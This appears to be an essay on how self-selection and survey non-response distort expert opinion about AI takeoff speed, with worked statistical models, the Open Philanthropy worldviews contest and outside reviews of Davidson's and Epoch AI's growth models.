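Pollsters usually deal with non-response by weighting, which gives more influence to the answers of underrepresented groups. Grace and colleagues found that women were 66 percent as likely as the average researcher to respond to AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Weighting can correct for this, but the effect would be small because women were about a tenth of the researchers. Even if women and men differed by 20 points on some question, weighting would change the overall result by less than one point.

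Weighting by age, sex or job works if the people in each category who answer think like those who don't, but it fails when people's opinions affect whether they answer. In the hypothetical survey below, researchers who expect a fast takeoff are twice as likely to respond as others in the same kind of job, and academics are twice as likely to respond as industry researchers with the same opinion.

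| | Academia | Industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Expect a fast takeoff | 180 (30%) | 200 (50%) | 380 (38%) |
| Of these, respond | 36 | 20 | 56 |
| Of the others, respond | 42 | 10 | 52 |
| Share of respondents who expect a fast takeoff | 46% | 67% | 52% |

The true share expecting a fast takeoff is 38 percent, and the unweighted survey finds 52 percent. Weighting by job raises the estimate to 54 percent because it gives more influence to industry, where a larger share of respondents expect a fast takeoff. So weighting can make the error worse, as Manski and Horowitz proved in general. Dominitz and Manski call weighting "useless" when an analyst knows nothing about the opinions of non-respondents.

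Comparing the careers of respondents and non-respondents has the same limitation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) made this comparison for AI Impacts' 2016 survey but could not rule out bias from unmeasured traits such as interest in the subject.

Unmeasured traits can matter a lot. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) linked a labour market survey to official records on the whole population. Participants had very different outcomes from non-participants, even after the researchers corrected for observable characteristics. No official records exist for opinions about takeoff, but researchers who survey those opinions could randomly vary the payment for taking part, as this study also did.

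A hypothetical survey offers half of its invited researchers $20 and the other half $200. At $20, 10 percent respond, and 60 percent of them expect a fast takeoff. At $200, 20 percent respond, and 45 percent of them expect one. If everyone who would answer for $20 would also answer for $200, and the money doesn't change what people say, then the higher payment attracted an additional 10 percent of invitees, of whom only 30 percent expect a fast takeoff. If at most 30 percent of the people who refuse even $200 expect one too, the true share among all invited researchers is between 9 and 33 percent, below the 45 percent among those who responded for $200.

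That last assumption could be wrong, because company researchers who expect the world to change within a few years may be the hardest people to recruit at any price, as Karger and colleagues suspected. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) develops a cheaper method that compares early respondents with late ones. It needs no special payments, but researchers still have to infer the views of people who never respond from the views of those who eventually did.

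### A model of two self-selected groups

Non-response affects people who have already chosen their careers. To study the choice of career itself, we can use a method the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s. Economists can observe wages only for people who have jobs, so Heckman used one equation for who has a job and another for how much they earn, and allowed unmeasured influences on the two to be correlated. Here, one equation can describe who enters a field and the other what they come to believe about takeoff.

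In this model, everyone has a disposition towards expecting rapid technological change, and dispositions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. People above 1, about 16 percent of the total, enter AI safety. People below 0, half of the total, enter economics, and the remaining 34 percent do something else. Everyone then studies takeoff and learns the same facts. Their views after study follow the same distribution, where higher numbers mean a faster takeoff and the mean of 0 represents informed opinion. Disposition and view have a correlation of 0.5.

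People above 1 have a mean disposition of 1.53, which is the height of the normal curve at 1 (0.242) divided by the area beyond it (0.159). People below 0 have a mean of −0.80. Multiplying each mean by the correlation gives the mean view in each field. AI safety researchers are 0.76 standard deviations above informed opinion and economists are 0.40 below it, although neither group knows anything that the other doesn't.

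Suppose that anyone with a view above 0 expects a fast takeoff. Half of the whole population would then expect one after studying the question, compared with 80 percent of safety researchers and 33 percent of economists. The table shows the results for weaker and stronger correlations.

| Correlation | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean view in AI safety | +0.31 | +0.76 | +1.22 |
| Mean view in economics | −0.16 | −0.40 | −0.64 |
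| Gap | 0.46 | 1.16 | 1.86 |
| Midpoint of the two means | +0.07 | +0.18 | +0.29 |
| Safety researchers who expect a fast takeoff | 62% | 80% | 96% |
| Economists who expect one | 44% | 33% | 20% |

The midpoint between the two fields' mean views is correct only if the fields are equally selective in opposite directions. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.18 too high, because safety researchers come from further out in the distribution than economists do. Weighting the fields by their size instead gives an estimate 0.12 too low, because it leaves out the people who entered neither field, whose mean view is 0.23.

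Informed opinion in this model is 34 percent of the way from the economists' mean to the safety researchers' mean. That figure depends on how selective each field is, but not on the correlation, which changes both groups' distances from informed opinion by the same proportion. AI safety employs a tiny fraction of the population. If only the one person in 1,000 with the strongest disposition entered it, the field's mean view would be 1.68 above informed opinion, and informed opinion would be 19 percent of the way from the economists to the safety researchers. The cutoff for economists is also invented, and the evidence that their profession selects for scepticism about AI is weak. If it doesn't select at all, economists who had studied the question would already hold the average informed view, and any correction would make their estimate worse.

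We can't infer the correlation from the gap between the groups, because knowledge can widen the gap as well as selection. Suppose safety researchers also know something that would raise anyone's view by 0.3. Informed opinion is then 0.3, and the gap is 1.46. Someone who attributed the whole gap to selection would infer a correlation of 0.63 and place informed opinion at 0.10.

To measure the correlation, researchers could record the dispositions of a random sample of people, pay them to study takeoff and then ask for their views. They could also use a lottery that changes who enters the field. If generous fellowships lowered the cutoff for entering AI safety from 1 to 0.5, the mean view in the field would fall by 0.08 if the correlation were 0.2, by 0.19 if it were 0.5 and by 0.31 if it were 0.8. To infer the correlation from the fall, they would also need to know how much informed views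 vary in the whole population.

The model's results also depend on assuming a normal distribution, especially for a small field drawn from its far end, where researchers would have the least data to check the assumption. So the model is better for identifying bad corrections, such as splitting the difference, than for producing a good one.

### Discounting agreement

If members of a group share a bias, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people. By a standard formula, a group of n people whose errors have a correlation of r is worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 people are worth about nine independent opinions, and with a correlation of 0.5, about two. No group, however large, is worth more than 1/r. A thousand economists who learned the same growth models could be worth no more than a few dozen people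 with unrelated backgrounds.

An opinion is stronger evidence when it goes against the views a group tends to select for. Suppose 95 percent of a field would expect a fast takeoff if one were coming, and 90 percent would expect it even if one weren't. Learning that another member expects it multiplies the odds of a fast takeoff by only 1.06, but learning that a member doesn't expect it halves them. For the same reason, it is more informative when a growth economist such as Growiec takes extreme outcomes seriously than when another safety researcher does. But journalists and podcast hosts look for people who disagree with their colleagues, so such people may be less common than they seem.

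Arguments need different treatment. AI Impacts notes that selection for optimism biases forecasts only to the extent that they rest on personal judgement rather than an explicit procedure that others can check. Anyone can repeat Cunningham and colleagues' calculation of when the feedback loop would sustain itself and get the same answer, whatever the economists hoped to find. Their outlook could still have affected which data they used and how they filled gaps in it. A critic can substitute the choices a sceptic would make and see whether the conclusion still holds. That takes more work than dismissing the calculation because of who did it, but it can show exactly where the two sides disagree.

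Readers should scrutinise economists who doubt explosive growth and specialists who study it equally. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) discussed a survey in which every economist thought it 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. He gave three reasons for caution: the economists did not specialise in such long forecasts and rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, they had seen growth figures only for the twentieth century, and nobody had asked them about extreme outcomes. These are good reasons, but specialists in explosive growth mostly chose the subject because they found the idea plausible, so a reader who discounts the economists for not specialising should also discount the specialists for self-selection.

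### Correcting only once

A reader can easily correct for the same bias twice. AGI researchers' timelines are two decades shorter than those of other AI researchers, and AI Impacts attributed part of this gap to excessive pessimism among the others. Someone who moved the AGI researchers' dates 20 years later and the other researchers' dates 20 years earlier would make the two groups swap places. If selection is the only cause of a gap, the two corrections should add up to the gap, as 0.76 and 0.40 add up to 1.16 in the model.

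The gap between two groups already includes the effects of salaries, wishful thinking and social pressure. A reader who removes the whole gap and then discounts company researchers because they own shares has counted the shares twice. Similarly, someone who gives less weight to the number of believers in a field shouldn't then discount each argument because a believer wrote it.

Entering a field and answering a survey are separate filters, so it can be right to correct for both. But if the correction comes from comparing a field's survey respondents with a random sample of people who have studied the question, it already covers both.

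### Paying people to study the question

All of these corrections require guesses about people missing from the data, so the better remedy is to get them to take part. An investigator could choose researchers at random, pay them to study takeoff and record their views before and after. Suppose 120 of 200 agree, and 48 of them end up expecting a fast takeoff. The share of all 200 who would expect one after studying it is then between 24 and 64 percent, a range less than half as wide as the one for Field's interviews. At $100 an hour for 40 hours each, paying the 120 participants would cost $480,000.

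Persuading 60 percent to take part would be difficult. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that only 6.2 percent of the AI researchers invited took part in a survey on whether AI systems can have experiences, though it offered about $50 and the invitations did not reveal the topic. AI Impacts got 15 percent for similar pay, so money alone doesn't determine the response rate. Gates came closer to a random sample but presented mainly one side of the case. Nobody seems to have run the full experiment on takeoff.

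Recording people's views when they enter a field would be much cheaper. A fellowship programme could ask everyone it admits a few questions about takeoff on the first day and repeat them every year, including after people leave. Unlike De Cruz's survey, this record would not depend on people's memories. The programme should wait until after admissions decisions to ask, because applicants might otherwise give the answers they think it wants. No one in any field that studies takeoff appears to have published such a record.

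### Prizes for critics

In March 2023, Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, sought criticism by offering $225,000 for six essays that might change its views on AI timelines and AI risk. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) described the contest as the spiritual successor to one run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that had since closed.

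Schukraft reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest received 135 submissions and that all six winners challenged some part of the case for worry. Quintin Pope's essay, one of two that won $50,000 each, argued that human evolution gives no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in an AI's abilities after which its training in good behaviour would stop working. Of the winning entries, his was the closest to the question of takeoff speed.

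Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that investors as a whole did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. People who expect to become much richer or die soon have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise if investors think such AI is near. Interest rates reflect the views of many people who would never answer a survey about AI, which avoids one kind of selection. But people with the most money influence rates most, and few investors had studied the question, so low rates are poor evidence of informed opinion.

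Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of the 2022 tournament, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. A few months earlier, the funder had recommended grants of $6.3 million for the institute's future research, 21 times as much as all the prize money. Long-term funding is probably a better way to get serious criticism. The prizes averaged about $1,700 per submission, which is little reward for someone who would need months to learn the subject. The contest therefore favoured people who already had an argument.

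It is unclear how much the funder learned. The organisers had said that an essay could help by changing a judge's estimate of when AGI would arrive or how likely a catastrophe was, or by clarifying a concept. When readers asked whether any of the essays had done so, Schukraft answered that the entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton". He also said sceptical winners were to be expected because the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own position. The list of winners is therefore not evidence of the balance of good arguments, although some readers took it as a sign that Open Philanthropy had become less worried about AI.

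In the discussion of *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, one reader feared that most of the effort would be wasted because outsiders didn't know which points had convinced the judges. The judges could have solved this by publishing their probabilities before and after reading each winning essay.

### Outside reviews of takeoff models

Open Philanthropy also asked outside experts to review drafts of Davidson's 2021 report. The reviewers included Korinek, Growiec and Trammell, who already took explosive growth seriously, and more sceptical economists such as Benjamin Jones. In his *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, Jones praises the report's balance but judges growth of 30 percent a year "very unlikely".

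Davidson argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent a year, and might do so again. Jones replied that the ratio depends on the starting point. If growth had started at 0.03 percent, the same history would be a hundredfold rise and would seem to support growth of 300 percent. History demonstrates an increase of about three percentage points. Davidson accepted that the ratio was sensitive and said he would rely on it less, but pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to dismiss the 3 percent growth that later happened.

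Jones and Davidson also disagreed about bottlenecks. Jones calculated that if AI did half of the economy's tasks with infinite productivity, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson got a fourfold increase. The difference comes from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task's output can make up for less of another's. If AI does half of the tasks with infinite productivity and the elasticity is s, output is multiplied by 2 to the power of s/(1 − s). Davidson used an elasticity of two thirds, which gives 4, while Jones's result implies about 0.37. A fourfold increase would allow about five years of growth at 30 percent, and a 50 percent increase would allow about a year and a half.

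Jones conceded that he might have overstated one comparison with all of human history, and that a decade of 30 percent growth was more plausible than a century of it. After the reviews, Davidson wrote in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that the chance of AI causing explosive growth this century was 10 percent or more. Nobody published his estimate from before the reviews, so we can't tell how much the reviews changed it.

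A review of Davidson's later report on takeoff speed shows that one reviewer can criticise a forecast in both directions. The report depends heavily on the gap between the computing power needed to train AI that can do the easiest valuable mental work and the computing power needed to train AI that can do all of it. According to *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, some of the evidence for the size of this gap was irrelevant. For example, the report considered how much more computing it takes to play Go like a master than like a beginner, but the gap depends on how much harder some kinds of work are than others. Davidson had also averaged several figures that were only minimums. The reviewer concluded that the report may have underestimated the gap, and a larger gap would mean a slower takeoff. But the reviewer also thought there was a good chance that takeoff would be much faster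 than the report suggested, because new techniques could produce sudden advances that the report's model left out.

Outsiders sometimes review such work without being commissioned. Trent Kannegieter studied the takeoff report, presented his findings to Davidson, and published them with Davidson's encouragement. He gave five arguments for later timelines. Anyone who volunteers for that much work is also self-selected, so commissions are useful mainly because they can reach people who would not volunteer.

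The research group Epoch AI got reviews from both sides for *GATE* (2025), its model of how AI automation could affect the economy. The model predicts growth of 2 to 20 times the recent rate of about 3 percent a year while AI takes over people's work. The economist Ben Golub recommended publication and praised the model for including bottlenecks, which he thought technology leaders often ignored. His main objection was that it held fixed how well people and AI complement each other, which will probably change as AI improves. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the model made "fatal assumptions" that amounted to ignoring AI's superhuman speed and ability. The model's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than his median forecast.

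Each reviewer noticed something that people in his field tend to care about. Epoch AI might have concluded that the model needed just a few extensions if it had asked only Golub, or decided to start again if it had asked only Greenblatt. Two reviewers can reveal assumptions that one field takes for granted, though they can't show what most economists or safety researchers think.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch AI also tested some objections to explosive growth, including the difficulty of moving workers into new jobs. The model still predicts explosive growth around the point of full automation, and growth of 12 percent a year once AI does 40 percent of tasks. But the model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task, so these tests can't address the objection of a critic such as Jones, who doubts that it will.

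### Does talk of bias replace argument?

A critic could say that talking about selection is a way to avoid examining people's arguments. It is much easier to say that safety researchers joined the field because they already believed in a fast takeoff, or that economists are defending the models they learned as students, than to find a mistake in their reasoning. The accusation can be made against any position because everyone comes to their opinions somehow. People who write about selection effects may even like the subject because it lets them dismiss a view they already disliked.

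The objection is right about the arguments themselves. A person with the time and training to check every step of the case for a fast takeoff should do that, and doesn't much need to know how many experts agree. But most politicians and journalists have neither, so they rely on what experts seem to think. Knowing that 80 percent agreement within a field might correspond to 50 percent among informed people corrects the evidence they use.

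Claims about selection can also be wrong, and paying a random sample of people to study the question could test them. Someone who says that a field is biased but can't name any result that would change their mind is using selection in the way the objection describes. Jones and Davidson did better in 2021, when they argued about the elasticity of substitution instead of each other's motives, and each conceded some points.
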